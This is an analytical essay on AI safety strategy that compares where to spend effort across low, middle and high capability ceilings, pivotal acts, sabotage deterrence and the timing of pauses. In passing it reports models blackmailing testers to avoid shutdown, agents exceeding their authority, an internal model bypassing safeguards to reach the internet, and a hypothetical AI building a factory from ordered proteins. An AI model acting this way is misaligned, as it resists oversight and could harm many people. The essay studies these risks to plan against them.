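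The answer is very sensitive to leverage. If leverage in the high case were 0.5 instead of 0.05, that case should get about 76% of the effort. The funder could get the same result by changing only the probabilities, but would have to raise the probability of the high case from 20% to about 71%, keeping the low and middle cases in the ratio 3:5. Two funders who agree about the ceiling can therefore disagree sharply about where to spend money, and nobody has measured leverage well enough to rule out a tenfold error.

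These shares describe everyone's effort together, so a single funder also has to consider what others are doing. Suppose others have already put 40 units into the low case, 50 into the middle case and 10 into the high case. The next unit is worth 1.25/50 = 0.025 in the middle case and 0.5/10 = 0.05 in the high case. A new funder with 10 units should spend all of them on the high case, even though only a quarter of the total effort should go there.

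### How much people can change in each case

People who favour working on the high case can cite this last calculation. Most of the risk is there, and they think few people are preparing for it. They can also argue that much of the work for the low case will happen anyway, because companies want to fix faults that annoy their customers and banks will fight AI fraud to protect their own money.

The argument for focusing on the low and middle cases is that, in those cases, people can still notice and correct mistakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, explains why this matters. If people can read a record of what an AI did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can change the training and check again. Once an AI does things too complex for people to understand, developers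 can no longer reliably tell whether a fix has worked.

*Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, gives some evidence that correction works well while people can still check the results. In 2025, many leading models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some examples and exercises to its training, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards such behaviour fell to almost zero in the company's tests. Leike thinks the models' ability to recognise tests explains only a small part of the improvement. Still, AI agents exceeded their authority in real incidents later in 2026, so good test results evidently did not mean the whole problem was solved.

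Researchers may also be able to increase their leverage in the high case. Hubinger hopes they will learn to monitor what an AI is thinking. He expects that judging an AI's behaviour will probably get harder as AI improves, but sees no fundamental reason why monitoring its thinking must. He also recommends "model organisms". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that the name comes from fruit flies and other species that are easy to study. Researchers set up a simplified situation in which a real AI model misbehaves, then test possible remedies where they can tell whether they work.

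This lets researchers practise on problems that resemble those of the high case. But they have to guess what those problems will be, and a remedy that works on a fault they created themselves may not work on one that a much more capable AI is hiding. The work gives good reason to doubt that leverage in the high case is near zero, though it may still be lower than in the middle case.

### Betting on one decisive system

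Some people expect leverage to be greatest in the high case because anyone who influenced the one AI system that ended up in control would influence everything after it. Vinding objects that they might choose the wrong system to influence, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose ten developers are equally likely to build the decisive system, and a project could reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if it reached the right one. A funder who picks one developer reduces the risk by an average of half a point. A law or professional norm that affected all ten would do as much good if it were a tenth as effective as the project. If the funder had good reason to think that one developer was 40% likely to build the system, the project would reduce the risk by an average of 2 points, and the law would have to be 40% as effective as the project to match it.

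Vinding suggests working on institutions and social values because they affect many people and systems at once. He also suggests building up money and a movement of supporters, both of which could shift to whatever turns out to matter. But a norm may be too vague to prevent a technical failure, and a movement may spend its money badly.

The objection is strongest against projects that depend on one company, such as placing sympathetic people on its staff. It is much weaker against publishing a safety method that anyone can copy, because the researcher doesn't have to guess who will build the decisive system, though somebody still has to persuade the builder to use the method.

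A bet on one system also fails if no system ever becomes decisive. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding argues that the ability to achieve goals depends on power plants, machines and the rest of the economy as well as on thinking. Many power plants and engines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even a brilliant designer could double their efficiency at most twice. This limit doesn't prevent an AI from building more of them or taking over existing ones, but it suggests that gaining control of the world would take longer than designing a better AI, which would give other people and systems time to respond.

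### Planning for a case people can win

If nothing could prevent a catastrophe in some version of the high case, effort aimed at that version has no leverage. A planner can ignore it and plan for one in which people can still prevent catastrophe. Card players call this "playing to your outs". A *Magic: The Gathering* player who is about to lose works out which cards could still save the game, then plays as if they will draw one of them next. The 2022 blog post recommends this attitude to AI risk, largely because it keeps people motivated.

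It goes wrong when planners do it repeatedly. Suppose a funder makes four assumptions:

- AI levels off in the middle case (50% likely).
- The leading company adopts the funder's safety method (30%).
- Governments allow two extra years to test it (20%).
- The method still works on the next generation of models (40%).

Each time, the funder reasons that the plan would fail without the assumption, so there is no harm in making it. But if the four assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 1.2%. A project that needed only the first assumption and offered a tenth of the benefit would have an expected benefit of 5% of the full amount, about four times that of the original plan.

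Yudkowsky has warned that people who keep assuming away bad news end up planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. A reader of the blog post recalls him saying that you can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. The combined probability of the assumptions matters more than how many there are, since one assumption with a 1% chance of being true is worse than three with a 90% chance each. People who never write their assumptions down are unlikely to notice how small that combined probability has become.

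The post replies that some assumptions are unavoidable. Avoiding extinction will probably require several things to go right, and someone has to work on each of them even if the others look unlikely. It is fair to distinguish these assumptions from one that only a single plan needs, which counts against that plan. If every successful plan needs the United States and China to cooperate, for example, assuming that they will does not favour one such plan over another.

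Readers also pointed out that card players know which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody has a full list of the ways to survive advanced AI. Someone who believes that only one way is left may accept a reckless plan, and could ruin a better option they hadn't thought of. A plan that does enormous damage is also much easier to make than one that solves the problem. The post's author agreed that this was a legitimate concern and recommended spending much of the effort looking for new options.

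### Choosing when to do the work

The value of safety work depends on when it is done as well as on how intelligent AI can become. In 2014 a survey of experts put the middle estimate for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that specific safety research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, because researchers might study the wrong danger or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. He thought that work on choosing a direction or attracting more people could be worth ten times as much if it came early. An hour of recruitment, for example, might eventually produce a hundred hours of research.

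Ord made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real or persuade other scientists to take it seriously. He also thought some research might require many steps in sequence, but he was less sure how early it would have to start.

Cotton-Barratt adds a reason to start sooner. If advanced AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each of them makes more difference. He compares AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with AI that arrives in the following 50 years:

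value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = (*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*n*₁/*n*₂) × (*r*₂/*r*₁)

Here 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI. For each scenario, *p* is its probability, *n* is how well people today can aim their work at it, and *r* is the total effort it will receive before the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied estimates, and the medians of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely.

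That calculation assumes work today doesn't attract more work in future. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes it does, and that effort keeps growing exponentially until the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work for late AI was therefore about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. He thinks the truth lies between the two models, and that neither kind of work is so much better that people should abandon the other.

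The estimates varied too much to support a more precise conclusion. Multiplying the lowest figures anyone gave for the three ratios in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The estimates are also old. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as after would replace 0.22 with 1. If nothing else changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour work for early AI. But the number of people working on AI safety has also grown greatly.

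*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview on the EA Forum, recommends a portfolio across time frames because different dates call for different work. Different ceilings also call for different work. Even if AI eventually reaches the high case, it will probably match the best experts first, so protection against expert-level AI is needed sooner. That is a reason to do some low-case and middle-case work first, but not to postpone all the rest. If AI takes over AI research, the time between expert level and the high case may be too short for research that needs many steps.

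### Anthropic's portfolio and what became of it

The AI company Anthropic adopted a similar approach in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which sets out three scenarios for how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific work would prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

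Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, where success is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, the company would raise the alarm so that the world could stop dangerous AI from being developed. It also promised to act as though it might be in the pessimistic one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't, because a pessimistic world could look safe until very powerful AI existed.

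These scenarios don't correspond exactly to the three ceilings. A superintelligence might be easy to make safe, and an expert-level AI might be good at hiding its faults. But if people can correct only what they can check, a higher ceiling makes the pessimistic scenario more likely.

More than two years later, Hubinger still held much the same view. He thought that most current models were fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly do what their developers intend. He described how hard the rest of the problem might be using a scale by his colleague Chris Olah. On that scale, the Apollo moon programme is harder than inventing the steam engine, and P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, is harder still. Hubinger thought it still very possible that the problem would be as hard as Apollo, and was somewhat sceptical that it would be as hard as P versus NP.

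His main reason was that developers had barely encountered the danger that worried him most. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophic problems from training AI on long real-world projects, such as running a company, because this training might reward AI for seeking power and hiding its aims. He had become less worried about an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, and had lowered his estimate for that stage from 5–10% to 1–5%. The good behaviour of current models is therefore evidence against some dangers but provides little evidence about others.

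Leike was more optimistic, but he agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He wants to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as human experts at safety research, then have it work on aligning superintelligence. If this succeeded, work on expert-level AI would raise leverage in the high case, so some of the 61% that the example assigns to the middle case would help there too.

The plan depends on the automated researchers making different mistakes, or on people noticing the ones they share. A reader told Leike that human scientists correct errors because independent groups check one another's work, whereas copies of one model may all misjudge the same result. Hubinger supports automating the research but doesn't want people to put off the hard problems until it is automated. Developers may have to solve some of those problems to make the automated researchers trustworthy,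 and a race between companies might leave too little time for the rest.

Anthropic has also raised an alarm without declaring that the pessimistic scenario is true. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in 2026 the company urged its rivals to pursue a form of AI arms control. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei could not see how to persuade others to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement. The 2023 plan treats the failure of safety methods as a key sign of the pessimistic scenario but sets no threshold for how much failure would be enough. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to tell when Anthropic should switch from trying to make more capable AI safe to trying to prevent its development.

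## Testing plans that rely on a pivotal act

If governments and companies can't agree to stop dangerous AI, one of them might try to stop all the others by itself. A *pivotal act* is a single deliberate action in which one actor uses advanced AI to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known advocate of thinking in these terms. A pivotal act requires AI far more capable than whatever would resist it, so few strategies depend as directly on how intelligent AI can become.

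### What a pivotal act would have to achieve

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an article on an AI alignment website, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer doesn't count, because developers would go on building dangerous AI. An AI would perform a pivotal act if it copied fifty researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed to work on making AI safe, even though they might fail. Under the narrower definition, copying the researchers would only be preparation for a pivotal act.

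Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a safe superintelligence and a black ace is a disaster. A card that raised the chance of the ace being red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not. This strict definition makes it harder for researchers to justify any useful project by claiming that it might indirectly save the world. It can also mislead planners, because many small improvements can add up to a large one.

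Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful an act would have to be to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He warns that a rival might catch up with a careful leader in six months, and expects five others to do so within two years.

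Yudkowsky also argues that no weak system, meaning one too limited to do serious harm even if its goals are wrong, could carry out a pivotal act. The people planning the act are about as capable as the people they would have to stop, so if an act that a weak system could carry out were enough, they could do it today without AI. They need an AI that can do things they can't work out for themselves, but an AI that could find and destroy every GPU could also destroy much else. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor, which melts down if its safety features fail. The AI's owner couldn't practise the act either, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

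This is a strong argument against hoping that, say, a helpful chatbot will improve public debate enough to save the world. But a job that people can't do now doesn't necessarily require something cleverer than people. Some jobs are impossible today only because they would take too many experts, and even in the low case, huge numbers of AI copies could attempt them. That many copies might not be safe either, so this objection weakens Yudkowsky's premise more than his conclusion.

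### A test of feasibility

A planner can ask how far ahead of its opponents an AI would have to be for the plan to work, and whether the owner could get that far ahead. None of the writers discussed here proposed the following test, and its numbers are illustrative. It measures everything in months of ordinary progress, meaning the distance AI research advances in a month without AI to speed it up. The plan is feasible only if:

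required margin ≤ min(lead × speed-up, ceiling, trust)

The right-hand side is the smallest of the three quantities in brackets. Lead × speed-up is how far the leader can advance before its rivals reach the point where the leader started to speed up. The ceiling is how much room there is to pull ahead of the strongest rival. Trust is the largest margin at which the owner still has good reason to believe that the AI will do what it is told.

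Suppose a company is four months ahead when its AI starts to make its research ten times as fast. By the time its rivals reach the same point four months later, the company has made 40 months of progress. If the rivals then get the same speed-up, the gap stays at 40 months. A plan that needs a 30-month lead is possible if the ceiling allows a 40-month lead and the AI can be trusted up to a 30-month lead. If the ceiling allows a lead of only 24 months, the plan is impossible, no matter how fast the research is or how obedient the AI is.

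The margin is much smaller if the rivals also have AI to help them from the start. If AI triples their research speed, they need only about 40 days to reach the company's starting point, and by then the company will have made about 13 months of progress instead of 40 months. A rival that stole the company's model would wipe out the lead.

The next table applies the test to the three cases, assuming that AI speeds up research more when the ceiling is higher.

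| Months of ordinary progress | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead × speed-up | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 50 = 200 |
| Ceiling | 6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Trust | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Largest usable margin | 6 | 24 | 30 |

A plan that needs a margin of 30 is possible only in the high case, and only if trust reaches 30 there. A high ceiling relaxes the first two limits but makes trust harder to achieve. At fifty times the ordinary speed of research, 30 months of progress takes about 18 days, which leaves little time to test each new version. If trust fell to 20, the plan would be impossible in all three cases. The owner could still build an AI with a margin of 200, and might use it if desperate or careless.

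Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods can't achieve even that. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, then hope that its good behaviour lasts when it becomes much more capable. Some faults, such as deceiving its developers, may not appear until then.

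Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually improves, so the AI would never have to make one drastic leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance, and that checking a proposal is usually much easier than coming up with it. If he is right, people could trust AI more as it becomes more capable. But many small improvements may still happen very quickly, and checking takes time. In the example, every month the company spends on testing instead of research reduces its margin by ten months.

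### How long leads last

Real leads may be much shorter than four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. If research runs ten times as fast, a seven-week lead gives a margin of about 16 months. A 30-month margin would require a speedup of nearly 19 times. Yudkowsky's figure of six months would give a margin of 60 months at tenfold speed.

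The time a model spends at the top only roughly measures its company's lead. A model loses first place when any other model passes it, including one from the same company, so a company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. Companies may also have better models that they haven't released, and those matter more for a secret project than the ones on sale. But a general index may hide a rival's strength in the skills it would need to resist, such as computer security. The seven-week figure is therefore a reason to doubt any plan that assumes a long lead, but not a firm limit on how long a lead can last.

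A government could lengthen the lead by taking over all of its country's AI companies, because it would then only have to stay ahead of foreign rivals. But the takeover would also signal to those rivals that the government was trying to get ahead of them.

### Time to build

Another objection is that a pivotal act is limited more by resources and building time than by intelligence. Someone who wanted to destroy every GPU with tiny robots would first need to make the robots. That might take new factories, machines to equip them, and many rounds of testing and repair. Even a bulk order of ordinary chips can take three months.

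The feasibility test can allow for this by subtracting building time from the lead. If the company in the example needs three months to build its equipment, it has only one month left for research. Its margin is then (4 − 3) × 10 = 10 months, much less than the 30 it needs. If building took the whole lead, faster research would not help.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could avoid most of the construction work. His example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds the rest. He uses the example to show how a hostile AI could kill everyone, but an obedient one could presumably use the same method to destroy chips. No known law of physics rules this out, but it assumes that the AI can get a completely new kind of machine to work with hardly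 any experiments, which people who expect the middle case doubt.

Sabotaging computers takes less equipment, but it is hard to do completely. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely believed to have been created by the United States and Israel, probably destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. A pivotal act would have to reach nearly every important AI project, including computers with no internet connection and spare chips in warehouses. Human programmers wrote Stuxnet, and they also wanted it to stay hidden, so it doesn't show what a superintelligence could do. It is better evidence about the low case, where AI would be no more skilled than those programmers.

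### The harm of planning one

Even a plan that never succeeds could do damage. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a company planning a pivotal act would have to hire people who were willing to take a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other organisations would stop trusting the company, and its own employees might stop trusting one another. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use the AI before somebody stopped them.

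Rivals would also react. A company that heard a competitor planned to destroy its hardware might fear for its employees' safety and rush to build a powerful AI first. That would shrink the competitor's lead, and trying to stay ahead would leave the competitor less time for the testing it needs before it can trust its own AI. Planning a pivotal act therefore makes it less feasible.

Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to shut down an AI that gets out of control, but he doesn't think the companies developing AI should build them. A company could instead show its most surprising results to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. One reader replied that it's no use saying "this is the UN's job" if nobody can persuade the UN to do it. Another suspected that many supporters of pivotal acts already expect them to fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work.

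The first reader is right that this is the main point of disagreement. Governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, which is some evidence for the pessimists. But the pessimists' plan also needs a government's tolerance, because a company can't easily hide such a large project from the state it operates in. A company that persuades its government to allow a pivotal act already has some of the political influence that the pessimists considered out of reach.

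### Sharing the work among many actors

Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions together bring about a change that would otherwise take a single drastic act. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) is an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

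Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers, decide when to fire the pulses, and deal with countries that refused to take part. Other readers asked what would happen if a device in the United States detected a rogue AI in China, and pointed out that a system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack.

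These problems with the immune system are serious, but most would be worse if one company built it. A process at least gives other people a chance to notice mistakes and object before the system covers the whole world. It also reduces the advantage anyone needs, because if five of the six strongest AI powers agree on how to shut down dangerous projects, they have to overcome only the sixth. Another of Critch's readers described a similar trade-off, in which a group with more political ability needs less technical ability.

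A process might therefore work in the low or middle case, where no one can gain the margin needed for a pivotal act. Its main weakness is that it is slow. If rivals would catch up within six months, an agreement that takes three years to put into practice would come too late. This is most likely in the high case. States could reduce the delay by preparing some parts in advance, and they might begin with a negotiated halt.

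Christiano objects to the search for pivotal acts altogether. He thinks weaker AI systems, if aligned, could reduce the danger in several ways, none decisive on its own. They could speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if trustworthy AI had already repaired most insecure servers, a hostile AI would have fewer to take over.

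Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, or about a 40% chance overall. If weaker systems helped people cut the yearly risk to 2% and solve the problem in four years, the total would fall to about 8% without anyone carrying out a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky would answer that all this may be useful but won't stop the next developer from destroying the world six months later. Whether he is right depends partly on whether AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects it will. He also expects that by the time one AI could overpower everyone with new technology, other AI systems will already have advanced human research enormously. In that case, its strongest rival will be much stronger too, and a huge lead will be harder to gain. If the danger comes first, gradual progress is much less reassuring. Christiano's position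 is stronger in the low and middle cases, because mistakes there are easier to survive.

### How other states would respond

A company that could disable all the world's chips would have a decisive strategic advantage, or close to one. Christiano points out that the company could use the same power to dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. The company might intend to stop at chips, but no government could rely on that.

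States would therefore have good reason to act while the company was still fairly weak. In the original example, it is only 13 months ahead after its first month of faster research, and doesn't get 40 months ahead until the end of the fourth. Its own government could send in the police. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret. He adds that anyone who prefers this route to ordinary politics must be extremely confident that politics will fail, especially since Yudkowsky himself thinks the AI would very probably kill everyone.

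The margin needed for a decisive advantage depends on what the opponents have. A state with nuclear weapons could deter an attacker with much better AI unless the attacker could find and disable nearly all of those weapons at once. An advantage large enough to win an ordinary war easily might therefore be far too small to give control of the world.

Some strategists want to make use of states' fear of one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, which it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack first. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks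 on data centres and extend to military strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

If sabotage worked, it would be a powerful obstacle to a pivotal act. An attack that delayed the company in the example by three months would cut its lead from four months to one and its margin from 40 months to 10. The company's government might forbid it from attempting a pivotal act because of the threat alone.

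The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it will know that the attack has happened, but a state that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It therefore needs to know how much progress the rival has made and be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them, and it questions whether sabotage would prevent a rival from making progress. It also warns that enormous stakes and great uncertainty would make each side's decisions volatile. Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

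CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain in 2026. The damage was moderate, but the attacks disrupted services from banking to shopping. The strikes make the threat of sabotage more believable, but Iran was already fighting a war and wasn't trying to stop an AI project. A project that could move its work to other data centres might recover within weeks.

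A rough calculation shows when a state might be tempted to attack. Suppose its leaders think that living under a rival's superintelligence would be five times as bad as the war that sabotage might start. If sabotage were certain to work, they would have a reason to attack once they put the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage above 20%. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40%. Doubt about whether sabotage would work therefore makes an attack less tempting, but it also makes the threat of one a weaker deterrent.

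Both thresholds depend on what leaders believe about the ceiling. In the low case, AI alone probably couldn't give anyone a decisive advantage over other major powers, but a government that wrongly expected the high case could still start a war to stop a rival from gaining one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. In the high case, a state would have the strongest reason to sabotage its rival but might have only weeks to notice the danger and act. Deterrence seems most useful in the middle case, where progress is slow enough for states to follow but a lead could still become dangerous.

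*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, a rival would need a larger advantage to impose its will, and the United States would have less reason to attack first. But a more resilient industry would also be harder to sabotage, so other states might doubt that they could stop an American bid for dominance and decide to strike early. The strategy is least likely to succeed in the high case, where a rival might invent weapons that nobody had thought to prepare for.

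## Testing a pause in each case

States that fear one another's AI projects could agree to slow or stop them instead of threatening sabotage. "Pause" can mean anything from one company postponing a training run to a worldwide ban. These plans differ greatly in how much cooperation they need and which benefits they give up.

### Four kinds of pause

A *company's pause* is the easiest to start, because one developer can do it alone, without inspectors or new laws. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as burning a lead, meaning that the leading developer stops to take extra precautions until a rival catches up.

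In a *coordinated slowdown*, several developers or states agree on how fast AI may advance. Ord mentions a limit on how much capability may rise each month. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

A *conditional halt* is a pause that begins when AI reaches a stated capability and ends when developers meet a stated safety standard. Altman and Brockman's proposed cap would work this way. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that developers would need safeguards in place before their systems crossed each new threshold.

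An *indefinite ban* has no end date. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one for AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Caps on the computing power used to train and run AI would enforce the ban. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks that combination. Humanity could later decide to go further, but only collectively and once it knew how to do so safely.

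Aguirre's ban would start at roughly the highest capability AI reaches in the low case. So even if the ceiling is low, the ban would forbid autonomous AI experts. These experts make the low case valuable, but they might also take over if there were huge numbers of them. A conditional halt with a threshold well above the best human experts would never begin in the low case, because AI would never reach the threshold.

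### When another year of delay pays

A further year of delay is worthwhile as long as:

Δ*p* × *V* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is how much a year's pause reduces the probability of catastrophe, *V* is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and *B* is the value lost by postponing AI's benefits for a year.

In the low case, *V* is only somewhat smaller, since a catastrophe would still destroy everything people already have. But *B* and Δ*p* are both small, so a pause gives up little and is also less needed. If the total risk is 1%, a pause of any length can remove at most one percentage point, whereas a one-year pause that removes a tenth of a 30% risk removes three points.

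### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them.

He counts only people alive today and looks for the superintelligence launch date that would give them the most years of life on average. He assumes they would live another 40 years without superintelligence. A successful launch would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years.

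Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls by the same percentage every year. We can rearrange his solution to show that waiting pays as long as:

*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

*P* is the current risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19%. The best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

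Bostrom doesn't discuss ceilings, but we can apply his formula to the three cases. The risks in the table and the 45-year life expectancy in the low case are illustrative. The other two life expectancies are Bostrom's, and he uses 60 years for a world in which AI fails to cure ageing. The risk falls by 10% a year in every case.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | 45 years | 60 years | 1,400 years |
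| Risk if developers launch at once | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Waiting pays until the risk falls to | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| Best delay | None | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

The best delay is almost the same in the middle and high cases. The danger is greater in the high case, but so are the benefits that people would miss by dying too soon.

The results depend heavily on how quickly safety work reduces the risk during the pause. If it reduced the risk by only 1% a year, the best delay would be zero in all three cases. If it reduced the risk by 50% a year, the best delay in the middle and high cases would be about three years, because the work would soon be done.

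### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a very capable AI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He calls the strategy of reaching this stage quickly and then pausing "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months but falls by less than a quarter over the next five years. If developers could launch such an AI today with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be about 16 months.

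In several versions of the model, the best plan is to build AI sooner than we otherwise would and then pause. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Competition already makes developers hurry, and nobody can guarantee that they will pause afterwards. Speeding up without pausing will probably make things worse.

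The late pause also relies on AI being safe until developers launch it. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In the high case, a model that escaped from a laboratory could cause the catastrophe before the pause began, so the pause should start earlier, even if safety work is slower at that stage. In the middle case, people would have a better chance of stopping an escaped model, so waiting until developers have built the system is more reasonable.

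### Who counts, and how much

Bostrom's basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It treats an average of 40 remaining years as if one person in 40 died each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the world loses only about 0.8% of its people a year. With that death rate and the high-case life expectancy, the formula favours waiting until the risk falls to about 6% rather than 19%, though this threshold would rise as today's population grew older.

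Leaving out future generations makes an even bigger difference. In reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Future generations would lose little if AI arrived a few decades later, but they would never exist if humanity died out.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower the chance of surviving that year. If the other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 33 years, compared with 4.5 years in the table. Binder was still surprised by how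 easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Choices that seem technical can also reverse the answer. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* list a best delay of zero in the basic model. The best delay becomes 29 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, but returns to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good. The tables are therefore a poor basis for choosing the length of a pause.

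### How much risk more wealth would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making life better. In one version of the model, the value of a year of life is:

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*

Here *c* is how much a person consumes compared with today. At today's level, *u* is 6, because Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Someone who consumed ten times as much would have a *u* of 6.9, and no amount of consumption would raise it above 7, a limit economists describe as *bounded utility*.

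If AI would make everyone infinitely rich, and without it they would never get richer, they should accept a risk of up to 1/7, or about 14%. Jones assumes they would get 2% richer each year anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. If AI instead raised growth to 10% a year, the limit would be about 5%.

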